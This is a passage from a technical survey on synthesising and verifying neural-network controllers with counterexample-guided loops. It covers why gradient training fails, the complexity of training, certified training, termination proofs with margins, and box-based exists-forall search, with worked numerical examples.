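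A run fails if both neurons start on the same half and neither switches, which has probability 1/2 · (3/4)² = 9/32. This includes the one in eight already mentioned. A run also fails if the neurons start on opposite halves and exactly one of them switches, which has probability 1/2 · 2 · (1/4) · (3/4) = 6/32. Training then removes the only neuron that could have controlled one of the halves. At least 15 runs in 32, or 47%, therefore fail, even though a person can solve the problem by hand.

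An engineer who knew this could set a1 = 1 and a2 = −1 and draw only w1 and w2 at random. Training would then always succeed, because neither neuron could switch. For a large network and a nonlinear system, nobody can work out the right starting weights with such a short calculation. Li and colleagues list the need for specially designed starting weights as a weakness of counterexample-guided training.

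### Inactive neurons in larger networks

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines the dead set of a ReLU neuron as the set of inputs for which it outputs 0, and defines a neuron as dead if this set covers the whole input domain. In the small example neither neuron is dead, but training goes wrong when their dead sets coincide, because half of the interval then has no active neuron.

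If a neuron in the first hidden layer is dead at the start of training, it stays dead, because its part of the gradient is always zero. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) uses this fact in its central proof. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, extended the argument to fully connected networks of any depth. With normally distributed starting weights, an activation such as ReLU and any of the usual variants of gradient descent, training has a positive probability of never approaching the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't give the size of this probability, except that it tends to 1 for very deep networks.

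In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved a stronger statement for ReLU networks. The probability that training misses the minimum tends to 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer becomes wider or the network deeper. The theorem assumes that the lowest possible loss is above zero, so it doesn't apply when a correct controller exists, because that controller has a loss of exactly zero. They also stress that training may still reach a loss close to the minimum.

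In the small example, extra width helps. Using 20 hidden neurons instead of two reduces the chance that all of them start on the same half from one in two to about one in 500,000, but it also gives the verifier a larger network to check.

### A loss measured at finitely many states

The learner's loss is also computed only on the states in its data, and each counterexample adds just one state.

More samples are a weak remedy when there are many state variables. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function with one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 70 times as much. They then proved how many samples any algorithm needs to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to within 1/1024 at every input. For d inputs, L layers of width at most 3d and weights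 of size at most c, the number is at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With three layers and c = 2, the bound is 9,216 samples for two inputs and about 6 × 10^14 for six. It holds even if the algorithm chooses each sample based on the previous ones.

A synthesis loop has an easier task than the algorithms in the theorem. It knows the dynamics, and it can use any function that meets the specification rather than having to reproduce a particular one. Its verifier also checks the states between samples, which those algorithms cannot do. Whether the loop must eventually run out of counterexamples is a separate problem that arises even with an ideal learner.

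### A correct candidate that the verifier can't accept

A run can also fail after the learner has done its job. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic on four boxes of width 1/2 and never splits them further. For u = kx with a negative gain k, the box [1/2, 1] gives

0.75 + k ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1.5 + k/2.

Both bounds lie within [−1, 1] only if −1.75 ≤ k ≤ −1, and the other boxes add no stricter condition. Every gain k from −2.5 to −0.5 is correct, so this verifier accepts only three-eighths of the correct range.

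The loss makes this worse because it can reach zero before the verifier can prove the controller correct. If the learner starts from u = −0.3x and has both x = 1 and x = −1 in its data, it lowers the gain until the loss reaches zero and stops just past −0.5, say at −0.51. The controller is now correct, but the verifier's upper bound on x⁺ is 1.245, so it returns "unknown". It can't return a counterexample because none exists, so the learner has zero loss and no new data, and the run stalls. The verifier would need about 100 boxes to accept this controller.

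Without splitting, the verifier would reject every network in the class, so no learner could succeed. Each network outputs 0 at x = 0, so the interval for u always contains 0, and the interval for x⁺ always contains [−1.5, 1.5].

### How hard it is to reach zero loss

A better optimiser than gradient descent would avoid some of these failures, but computational complexity limits the guarantees possible for any optimiser. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights fit a given list of training examples exactly, even for networks with two inputs.

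The proof turns a logical formula into a list of data points. Four ReLUs can form a ridge, a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. The arrangement of the points lets each ridge run in only a few directions, and each direction represents a logical choice. A network of the given size can fit every point with zero error if and only if the formula has a solution of the required kind.

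A specification can require a particular control input at a particular state, and the learner then has to fit labelled points. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time learner can find zero-loss weights whenever they exist. The same limit applies to learners that only guarantee a loss within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, because when the lowest loss is zero, theirs must be zero too.

Training appears to be harder still when weights can be arbitrary real numbers. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) showed that it is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most researchers expect to be harder than any problem in NP. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends this result to ordinary two-layer networks and shows that adding a second output neuron,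 as a controller for two motors would require, is enough to make training this hard. But computers store weights with finitely many digits, and *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proved that training ReLU networks with such weights is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can quickly check the loss of any proposed weights.

These are worst-case results, and they have two exceptions. The first is that, as Froese and Hertrich note, an exact fit always exists if the network has at least as many hidden neurons as data points. But fitting the data doesn't determine how the controller behaves at other states, and the network has to grow with every counterexample to keep this guarantee.

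The other exception is a very small network. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite takes on the order of 2^k · n^(dk) steps for k hidden neurons, d inputs and n data points, times a factor for the length of the numbers. Leaving out that factor, this is 4 · 49 = 196 for the small example with seven data points, and about 10^86 for 20 neurons, two inputs and 100 points. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for all networks of a fixed size in which each hidden neuron has at most one outgoing connection. The small network has this form, so its failures come from gradient descent rather than the difficulty of the problem.

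### Design-while-Verify

One response to a weak training signal is to give the learner more of what the verifier computes. *Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this for reach-avoid specifications in continuous time, with a controller that updates its output at fixed intervals. The method calls the verifier before every weight update, whereas earlier practice was to train a controller first and verify it afterwards.

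The verifier computes a reachable set up to a final time, and the method calculates two numbers from it:

- d_u is the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set or, if they overlap, minus the size of the overlap.
- d_g is the size of the overlap between the reachable set and the goal set or, if they don't overlap, minus the distance between them.

Both numbers should be positive. Unlike a "refuted" verdict, they measure how far the candidate is from success, so the learner can use them to check whether a change helped. A second version of the method replaces them with Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

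Reachability tools are complex programs with no formula for their derivatives. The method therefore changes the weights θ by a small perturbation p in both directions, runs the verifier on both versions and estimates the gradient as

(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

It starts from random weights and repeats this until the reachable set avoids the unsafe set and intersects the goal set, or until it reaches a preset maximum of N updates.

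A reachable set that touches the goal does not prove that the system reaches it, because the set is an over-approximation and some trajectories may miss. A further search divides the initial set into pieces and keeps those whose entire reachable set lies inside the goal at some moment. By the soundness theorem, the controlled system starting from any state in the remaining pieces reaches the goal without entering the unsafe set.

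The theorem's guarantee holds only if the loop ends because a candidate passes, and the pseudocode doesn't enforce this condition. The loop also ends when the updates run out, and the algorithm returns the current weights in either case. The later search checks only whether the system reaches the goal, not whether it is safe, so an implementation has to record why the loop ended.

Wang and colleagues say the method is incomplete for two reasons. The learner follows an approximate gradient, which may not lead to a suitable controller even if one exists. The available reachability tools for nonlinear systems are also incomplete, so the search may fail to find a suitable initial set for a controller that has one.

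Even an exact gradient can be zero or lead to a poor local minimum. The paper's optimality theorem for the Wasserstein version bounds the gap between the point where training settles and the best possible result. However, the Wasserstein distance is convex in the final distribution of states but not in the weights. The bound therefore includes a term for how poorly a linear change of the weights can move one distribution to the other, and this term is not guaranteed to be small.

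The experiments compared the method with two reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a controller by rewarding good behaviour in simulation. SVG (stochastic value gradients) uses a model of the system, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) does not. The table gives the average number of iterations and the verdict on the final controller.

| System | SVG | DDPG | Design-while-Verify |
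|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, linear controller | 401, unsafe | 13,600, unknown | 62–64, verified |
| Van der Pol oscillator, neural controller | 388, unsafe | 13,700, unknown | 9–12, verified |
| System with three state variables, neural controller | 295, verified | 9,000, unsafe | 6–42, verified |

The DDPG controllers for cruise control and the oscillator were safe in 99.8% and 100% of 500 simulated runs, respectively, but the verifier could not prove either one safe. Verification after training could not correct this. With the verifier inside the loop, training moved towards controllers that the verifier could verify.

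Comparing iteration counts exaggerates the advantage, because an iteration takes far longer when it includes reachability analysis. On the oscillator, an iteration averaged 516 seconds with the tool ReachNN and 72 seconds with the newer POLAR. Nine iterations with ReachNN therefore took about 77 minutes.

A controller labeled "verified" may also have a guarantee for only part of the requested initial set. For the oscillator with the d_u and d_g measures, the search kept only 60% of that set, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest. The Wasserstein version covered the whole set.

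A more precise verifier gives the learner better information but takes longer to run. When Wang and colleagues made ReachNN compute tighter reachable sets for the oscillator, training needed about seven iterations instead of nine, but each took about 780 seconds instead of 516. The total time rose 18%, from about 4,640 to 5,460 seconds. Tighter sets could still save time on a harder problem, since a loose reachable set may never pass the test.

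### Training against the verifier's own bounds

Certified training removes the mismatch between the learner's loss and the verifier's test by using the verifier's bound as the loss. The learner then reduces the same quantity that has to fall for the proof to succeed.

In the stalled run above, the gain k was −0.51 and the ordinary loss was zero. The verifier's upper bound on the box [1/2, 1] was 1.5 + k/2 = 1.245, which is 0.245 too high. Using this excess as the loss gives a nonzero gradient, and training lowers the gain to −1. All four boxes then pass, so the same verifier accepts the new controller.

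Li and colleagues describe a version for large problems that *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) introduced. α,β-CROWN computes its linear bounds with ordinary matrix operations, so a program can differentiate them with respect to the weights instead of estimating gradients by perturbation. As in the proof method of Kong and colleagues, the loss combines bounds on boxes that cover the region, and the method splits boxes whose bounds stay too loose. It can also search the boxes for counterexamples and add them to the loss. For a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a controller and certificate that α,β-CROWN verified five times faster than those from a counterexample-guided loop.

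In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu (2023) applied the same idea to controllers that are short programs instead of neural networks. A typical program tests a linear condition on the state and then applies one of two linear rules. They chose programs because repeatedly verifying neural controllers was too slow. On one benchmark, a verifier for neural controllers took more than 13,000 seconds to compute reachable sets that were too loose to use.

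The tool VEL starts from a program trained by reinforcement learning. One such program steered an oscillator to its goal in extensive simulations, but the verifier's over-approximation of the reachable states kept expanding, so the proof failed. Since a counterexample from this set may be spurious, VEL instead computes a loss that measures how far the set's worst point is from meeting the specification, whether or not the real system can reach it. If the loss is zero, the controller is correct. VEL estimates the gradient of the loss by adding random noise to the program's parameters and running the verifier on each variant.

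VEL produced verified controllers for all 14 benchmark tasks. Seven of the initial programs passed verification immediately, so only the other seven tested the training loop, which took between 2 and 196 seconds in total per task. In plots averaged over five random seeds, the loss fell to zero. VEL can change a controller that already behaves well so that its behaviour is also easy to prove, which ordinary training does not reward.

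Wang and Zhu acknowledge that training may converge "with a nonzero correctness loss". They attribute this to the undecidability of the verification problem, but the cause can be much simpler. Even with a tighter bound, the loss is a non-convex function of the weights.

The one-in-eight starts in the small example show this. When a1 and a2 are positive, a1·x and a2·x are negative everywhere on the box [−1, −1/2], so both ReLUs output exactly 0 and the verifier computes the exact range of x⁺, from −1.5 to −0.75. The excess is 0.5, and small changes to the weights don't affect it, so certified training has a zero gradient there, just as ordinary training does at x = −1. Splitting the box doesn't help, because the bounds are already exact. Estimating the gradient by perturbation helps only if the perturbation is large enough to change the sign of a1 or a2.

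## Whether the counterexample loop must end

The loop might never stop, even with a perfect optimiser in place of gradient descent. To study this problem separately, we assume an ideal learner that, in every round, either finds a candidate satisfying the conditions at all the counterexamples stored so far or proves that the class contains no such candidate. We also assume that the verifier is sound, complete and always finishes, so every rejection comes with a real counterexample.

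Each round then corrects all the known mistakes, but the region contains infinitely many other states where the next candidate could fail. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) lists three possible outcomes for its loop: it finds a certificate, proves that none exists, or runs forever.

### Finite controller classes

The loop must end if the class contains finitely many controllers, say M. When the verifier refutes a candidate at a state x, every later candidate satisfies the conditions at x, so the learner never proposes the refuted one again. Each counterexample therefore eliminates at least one controller, and there can be at most M counterexamples.

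A correct controller satisfies the conditions at every state, so no counterexample eliminates it. If the class contains a correct controller, the loop returns one after at most M − 1 counterexamples. Otherwise the learner runs out of candidates, which proves that the class contains no correct controller. Under these assumptions the procedure is complete as well as sound.

For instance, restrict the small example to linear controllers u = kx with the eleven gains 0, −0.1, −0.2, …, −1. The first candidate, k = 0, gives x⁺ = 1.5x. If the verifier returns x = 1, this counterexample eliminates the five gains from 0 to −0.4, and the other six are correct. If it returns x = 0.7, which moves to 1.05, the counterexample eliminates only k = 0.

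The proof also needs a learner that remembers every counterexample. Suppose a class has three controllers, where A fails only at x = 1, B fails only at x = −1 and C is correct. A learner that keeps only the latest counterexample can alternate between A and B forever without trying C.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, studied the minimum number of examples needed to find a correct member of a finite class. When only one member is correct, the worst case takes at least as many examples as a helpful teacher would need to single out a member. This number, called the teaching dimension, can be as high as M − 1 for a class of M members. Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard.

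Every network class on a computer is finite, since each weight is stored in finitely many bits. But four 32-bit weights already have about 3 × 10^38 possible settings, so the proof gives no useful limit on the running time. The proof also covers only a learner that searches these stored values directly. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), repair tools usually search over real-valued weights and round them afterwards. The paper shows that deciding whether a repair exists is in a different complexity class for a finite grid of weights than for real weights. It recommends that a tool state which problem it solves.

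The same counting works when the verifier checks only finitely many states. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses it for certificates showing that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. The verifier checks N grid points and requires a margin at each one that is large enough to cover the states in between. If the learner always achieves that margin at the stored points, no grid point can be a counterexample twice, so the loop ends after at most N additions to the data. With 100 points per axis and six state variables, N is 10^12. Preciado notes that the bound can be enormous and does not predict practical training time.

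### Infinite classes and the kind of counterexample

For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia give no general guarantee that the loop ends. They study which classes a loop can learn and how this depends on the counterexamples and the learner's memory.

They represent a program by the set of its behaviours, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner receives a stream that eventually includes every behaviour of the correct program. The verifier can also return a counterexample, a behaviour that the candidate program has and the correct program lacks. The learner succeeds if, from some round on, it always proposes the correct program, even if it can't tell that it has finished. The table compares three special kinds of counterexample with arbitrary ones.

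| Counterexamples the verifier returns | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest | Learns the same classes | Learns the same classes |
| Only those below a fixed size | Learns fewer | Learns fewer |
| Only those smaller than some correct behaviour already seen | Learns fewer | Gains some classes and loses others |

Receiving the smallest counterexample adds nothing because the learner can find it from any counterexample c. The learner can query the verifier on 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c, and the first number the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample.

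The examples that Jha and Seshia give for the "learns fewer" entries don't quite prove them, because in each case the stream of correct behaviours is enough to identify the program without any counterexamples. The argument does work for a slightly larger class, which contains every set {0, 1, …, i} and the set of all whole numbers. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first proposes the full set. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the learner switches to {0, …, i}, where i is the largest correct number seen so far. Under either restriction, every counterexample to the full set may be too large for the verifier to return, so the learner can't distinguish a long finite set from the infinite one.

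The gain in the last entry arises because the verifier's responses in that setting depend on which correct behaviours have already appeared. A learner with little memory can therefore use well-chosen queries to recover examples it no longer stores.

The first row of the table doesn't apply to controllers. Only finitely many whole numbers are smaller than c, but infinitely many states may violate a condition more severely than a given counterexample, so no finite series of such questions is guaranteed to find the worst one. Jha and Seshia also ask whether any learner could succeed, whereas a synthesis tool uses one specific learner. With a fixed learner and continuous states, the choice of counterexample can decide whether the loop ends.

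### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius and colleagues proved this for the repair of neural networks, where a trained network violates its specification and the loop has to change its weights. They write the task as

minimise J(θ) subject to h(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here θ stands for the weights, X is the set of inputs, and h is the satisfaction function, which is negative where the specification fails. J is the objective, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. A problem with infinitely many constraints of this kind is a robust optimisation problem. Controller synthesis has the same form, with states as inputs.

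The learner minimises J subject to h(θ, x) ≥ 0 at the stored counterexamples only. The verifier then finds the input where h is lowest and, if h is negative there, adds that input to the stored counterexamples.

If this loop ends, the final weights are both correct and optimal. They satisfy all the constraints and minimise J subject to only some of them, and adding the remaining constraints can't make a lower value of J possible.

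Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends if h is linear in x and X is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so every counterexample is a corner. There are finitely many corners, and the learner never again violates the specification at a stored one. The result covers linear regression models and linear classifiers with linear specifications.

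The proof extends to a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box. The neuron's output is monotone in each input when the others are fixed, so from any worst input we can move along each axis in turn to a side of the box without increasing h, and end at a corner. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners, so six inputs allow at most 64 counterexamples.

A network with several neurons can have its worst input anywhere in the region, and that input can move whenever the weights change. If the region is also unbounded, the loop may never end. In the simplest example from the paper, the requirement is

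ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real x,

and the learner minimises ReLU(−θ), which is zero for every θ ≥ 0. Suppose it starts with θ = 0. At x = 0 the left-hand side is 0, so the verifier can return this input. To satisfy the condition there without making θ negative, the learner needs θ ≥ 1. At θ = 1 the verifier can return x = 1, which requires θ ≥ 2, and so on without end. Every θ ≤ −1 is correct, so each round moves further from a solution.

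This example is not a serious problem for controller synthesis, because most specifications concern a bounded set of states. Boetius and colleagues also point out that gradient-based methods could not complete a round of the loop on this example, because h is flat at the worst inputs and its gradient gives no direction for improvement.

### Any counterexample instead of the worst one

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers, and they call a verifier optimal if it always returns the worst violation. They proved that an early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever, even when the region is bounded and there is only one weight.

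In their example, the requirement is θ − x ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1], and the learner minimises |θ|. The correct answer is θ = 1. The learner starts at θ = 0, and the Nth counterexample is

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

To satisfy θ ≥ x with |θ| as small as possible, the learner sets θ to the largest stored counterexample, which is always the latest one.

| Counterexamples stored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 98 |
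|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.49 |

Each new counterexample is slightly larger than θ, so it is valid. But θ only approaches 1/2, so it never reaches 1. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, after which the learner would set θ = 1 and the loop would end.

Random counterexamples would help, but they wouldn't end the loop either. If the verifier chose x uniformly between θ and 1, the distance from θ to 1 would halve on average in each round and average about a millionth after 20 rounds. But the chance of ever drawing exactly 1 is zero, so θ would remain slightly too small.

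The small example behaves the same way. The closed loop is x⁺ = sx for positive x and has another slope for negative x. On each side, |x⁺| is largest at the end of the interval, so with an optimal verifier and an ideal learner the loop needs at most two counterexamples, 1 and −1. An early-exit verifier might instead return 0.8, 0.85, 0.875 and so on, approaching 0.9. If the learner lowers s only as far as each counterexample requires, s falls from 1.25 to 1.18 to 1.14 and approaches 1.11, so it never meets the requirement s ≤ 1.

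### How a margin restores termination

In both examples the learner satisfies each stored condition with no margin, so the next candidate can be almost identical to the last. Requiring a margin prevents this. Suppose training requires h(θ, x) ≥ m at every stored state, for some fixed m > 0, while the verifier still checks only h(θ, x) ≥ 0. Suppose also that, for some constant L, moving θ by a distance d changes h at any state by at most Ld.

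If the verifier refutes a candidate θ at the state x, then h(θ, x) is below 0. Every later candidate θ′ has h(θ′, x) ≥ m. The two values differ by more than m, so θ and θ′ are more than m/L apart. This is true of every pair of candidates.

A bounded set has room for only finitely many points this far apart. Let the weights be p numbers in a ball of radius R, and draw a ball of radius m/2L around each candidate. These small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2L. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most

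(1 + 2RL/m)^p

candidates. The argument works for any choice of counterexamples, so an early-exit verifier is good enough.

In the θ − x example, L = 1. With m = 0.1, the learner must set θ at least 0.1 above every stored counterexample, and each new counterexample is larger than the current θ. Every round therefore raises θ by more than 0.1, so θ exceeds 1 after at most 10 counterexamples, or 11 candidates. The general formula gives a similar bound of 12 candidates, with R = 0.55 because θ stays between 0 and 1.1.

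The troublesome sequence now supplies only three counterexamples. The first, 1/6, gives θ = 0.267, which already satisfies the condition at 1/4. The next valid counterexample is 3/10, which gives θ = 0.4, followed by 9/22, which gives θ = 0.509. No number in the sequence is that large, so the verifier has to return a counterexample from outside it. In the construction of Boetius and colleagues, it returns x = 1, and the loop ends with θ = 1.1.

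Requiring a margin m makes the loop incomplete. If the class allowed only θ ≤ 1, then θ = 1 would be correct but would have no margin at x = 1. A learner that required a margin of 0.1 would eventually run out of candidates and stop, although a solution exists. Running out of candidates therefore proves only that no controller in the class satisfies the conditions by at least m at every state.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015) used a margin for controllers that switch between a few fixed modes, in *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*. Their learner chooses the coefficients of a polynomial certificate from a bounded box. At any stored state, the conditions are linear in these coefficients, so the solver Z3 can find values that satisfy every stored condition or prove that none exist, which makes this an ideal learner. They proved that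 with a margin, each rejection removes a ball of fixed radius around the rejected coefficients, so the loop must end. They suggest halving the margin and searching again if no candidates remain.

The loop terminates in theory, but the first version needed so many counterexamples that it failed on most benchmarks, because successive counterexamples were nearly the same, as were successive candidates. The revised version made the solver look for large violations first and accept smaller ones only when it found none. With this change, the benchmarks it solved took between 1 and 36 rounds. The remaining runs failed because dReal ran out of time, not because the number of rounds grew too large.

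The general bound is far higher than these counts. For the small network, weights within a radius of R = 3 give L = 3. With m = 0.1, the bound is then 181^4, or about a billion candidates. With 100 weights and the same R, L and m, it is about 10^226.

The termination argument needs a further condition when counterexamples can be spurious. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) proves a similar margin theorem and warns that a spurious counterexample from a δ-complete solver may not eliminate any candidates, so the loop makes no progress. A margin m larger than δ prevents this. The solver may return a state where the rejected candidate's h is positive but at most δ. Later candidates must have an h of at least m at that state, so they lie at least (m − δ)/L away from the rejected candidate.

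The margin and the weights must also stay bounded. The grid verifier requires a margin proportional to how fast the condition changes between states, so a natural response to each rejection is to raise the training margin to match. The learner can then meet each new margin by scaling up the same certificate, but the verifier rejects it again because doubling a certificate doubles both its margin and its rate of change. Preciado proves that this can continue forever in classes that allow unlimited scaling. Dividing the condition by a measure of the certificate's size removes the problem, though this did not lead to more verified certificates in Preciado's matched experiments.

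### The open case of networks with bounded inputs

The theorems of Boetius and colleagues don't cover the case that matters most for controllers, which is a neural network with a bounded set of inputs, an optimal verifier and no margin. The proof for single neurons doesn't apply here because the worst input need not be a corner of the input set. The construction for unbounded inputs doesn't apply either, because the counterexamples can't grow without bound.

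The question still seems to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), which extends the method to learned controllers, repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to terminate in general, citing the 2023 paper.

However, the distance argument settles much of what matters in practice. If the weights stay in a ball of radius R, the worst violation must fall below any chosen positive number after finitely many rounds, even without a margin in training. Suppose an optimal verifier finds a violation of at least m, so that h(θ, x) ≤ −m at the worst state x. Later candidates have h(θ′, x) ≥ 0, so they lie at least m/L away from θ. Violations this large can therefore occur in at most (1 + 2RL/m)^p rounds. It remains open whether the worst violation must reach exactly zero, and whether the weights might grow without limit.

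An early-exit verifier gives no such assurance. In the θ − x example, the counterexamples it returns have smaller and smaller violations, while the worst violation, at x = 1, never falls below 1/2.

### Experiments with both kinds of verifier

Boetius and colleagues tested whether this theoretical disadvantage matters in practice. They modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst one, and used both versions to repair four kinds of network:

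- ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions;
- a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset;
- networks that help to locate entries in a database;
- a network that predicts whether two particles will collide.

| Networks | Repair tasks | Success with the worst counterexample | Success with the first one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82% | 100% |
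| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

On the two larger kinds of network, ACAS Xu and digits, the optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, as expected from the theory. But each round took longer, so the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases. The optimal verifier succeeded less often because of time limits. The other failures occurred when the learner could not correct all the stored counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues saw no run with an exceptionally high number of rounds for either verifier.

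Gradient descent can find counterexamples quickly, but it can't prove that none remain. For the digit classifier, the fastest method in 70% of the tasks was to search by gradient descent first and call the early-exit verifier only when that search found no more counterexamples. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26% of the tasks, and the optimal verifier in none. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same gradient search generally found no counterexamples.

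They leave open why the loop ends in practice with an early-exit verifier. Part of the reason may be that their learner required each stored condition to hold with a margin of 0.0001. Their non-termination proof assumes no margin, so it doesn't apply to these runs. But the margin can't explain why the runs were short, because the bound for thousands of weights and such a small margin is enormous. A more likely explanation is that ordinary solvers don't return counterexamples as unhelpful as the proof allows, though in Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's experience they sometimes come close.

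Another experiment measured how many solutions a loop can miss. For linear regression models, only the corners of the input set matter, so Boetius and colleagues could list every constraint in advance and solve the whole problem at once with quadratic programming. Apart from a safety margin of 0.01, this method finds a repair whenever one exists. On 100 database models with the stricter of two error limits, it succeeded in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for Ouroboros, which are both counterexample-guided tools.

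At least 14 of the 100 models therefore had a repair that SpecRepair did not find. The termination theorem covers models of this kind, but it assumes that the learner solves each round exactly and that the number of rounds has no limit. SpecRepair used gradient descent and had a limit of two rounds. Ouroboros had a limit of five rounds and retrained on the enlarged dataset, but retraining doesn't force the model to satisfy the stored conditions.

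### Why gradient training is not an ideal learner

The termination proofs also do not cover most neural synthesis loops, because gradient descent with a fixed number of steps is not guaranteed either to find a candidate that satisfies every stored condition or to prove that none exists.

One reason is that the loss only penalises deviations from the required conditions, which is why Abate describes the learner in these loops as imprecise. The loss is also usually an average over the data. With 1,000 stored states, a violation of 0.05 at one of them adds only 0.00005 to the average, so training may stop before correcting it or leave it in place to reduce the loss at other states. Training can also get stuck at weights where the gradient is zero, as it does from many starting points in the small example.

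If a candidate still violates a stored condition, the verifier can return the same state again. That counterexample rules out no new candidates, and the next candidate may be arbitrarily close or identical to the last one. The counting proof for finite classes and the distance argument for margins both fail here. Adding a margin to the loss doesn't repair them, because the learner may not achieve the margin either.

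Preciado states that the termination theorem applies to an idealised learner, while the experiments use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a fixed number of steps. Keeping the weights in a bounded set doesn't make the theorem apply to the experiments, because moving the weights back into the set after training can make the loss positive again, and the set may contain no weights that achieve the required margin.

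A gradient learner also can't prove that no suitable weights exist, because it can stop at a positive loss even when there are suitable weights elsewhere. Z3 can prove that no suitable coefficients are left. But a neural network's weights enter its conditions nonlinearly, so an exact learner has to solve a much harder problem in every round, unless a method such as δ-complete exists-forall search handles the weights and the states together.

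## Synthesis methods that guarantee to find a controller if one exists

Gradient-based training tries one setting of the weights at a time and can miss the ones that work. A complete method must account for every setting, either by ruling out whole regions of weights or by restricting the class of controllers until an exact search is possible. Some of these methods can also prove that no suitable controller exists.

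### Searching boxes of parameters

The requirement has the form f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every state x, where θ stands for the parameters. In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) search for θ using boxes, each of which gives a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. They do not propose candidate values of θ.

1. Start with one box that contains all the allowed parameter settings.
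2. Search for a counterexample, meaning a state x at which f(θ, x) is negative for some θ in the box.
3. Keep this x fixed and use interval arithmetic to cut away parameters that fail there. If nothing is left, discard the box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no counterexample remains or the cuts stop shrinking the box. If the box is still too large, halve it and treat both halves in the same way.

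In the small example, the candidates are the linear controllers u = kx with k between −3 and 0. With k = 0, the state x = 1 moves to 1.5, so x = 1 is a counterexample. The requirement at this state is |1.5 + k| ≤ 1, which narrows the range of k to [−2.5, −0.5]. Every k in this range gives a correct controller, so the search needs only one counterexample.

Cutting with the counterexample x = 0.8 would have left the interval [−2.75, −0.25] and required another round. The method therefore uses local optimisation to make each violation worse before cutting. This made the solver faster on 21 of 24 test problems from global optimisation, in one case by a factor of about 250.

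This method easily rules out the starting weights that trap gradient descent. If each of the small network's four weights ranges over [−2, 2], halving the ranges of a1 and a2 gives four boxes. In the box where a1 and a2 are both positive or zero, both ReLUs output 0 at x = −1, so the state moves to −1.5 whatever w1 and w2 are. This one counterexample removes the whole box, which is a quarter of the weight space. In the same way, x = 1 removes the box where a1 and a2 are both negative or zero. Gradient descent gets stuck in these regions because f is flat there, and the same flatness allows a single counterexample to remove each one.

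### Three tolerances

The search for a counterexample can involve sines and exponentials, so it needs a δ-complete solver, which may return a spurious counterexample. This wastes time in an ordinary synthesis loop, but here it could produce a wrong answer. A spurious counterexample removes nothing from the box, so the method would keep halving the box until it was below the size limit and then report success, even if the box contained no solution.

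Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao prevent this by strengthening the query. The solver looks for f(θ, x) ≤ −ε instead of f(θ, x) < 0, using its own tolerance δ′, and the three tolerances satisfy

0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

If the solver returns a state x, then f(θ, x) ≤ −ε + δ′ for some θ in the box. This bound is negative because δ′ < ε, so x is a real counterexample for that θ. If the solver returns no state, then f is above −ε for every θ in the box and every x. Since ε < δ, the whole box satisfies the condition to within δ. The experiments used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ.

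The halving must end for much the same reason that the counterexample loop ends when there is a margin. A counterexample for one θ also rules out every setting within a fixed distance of it, so it removes any sufficiently small box containing θ.

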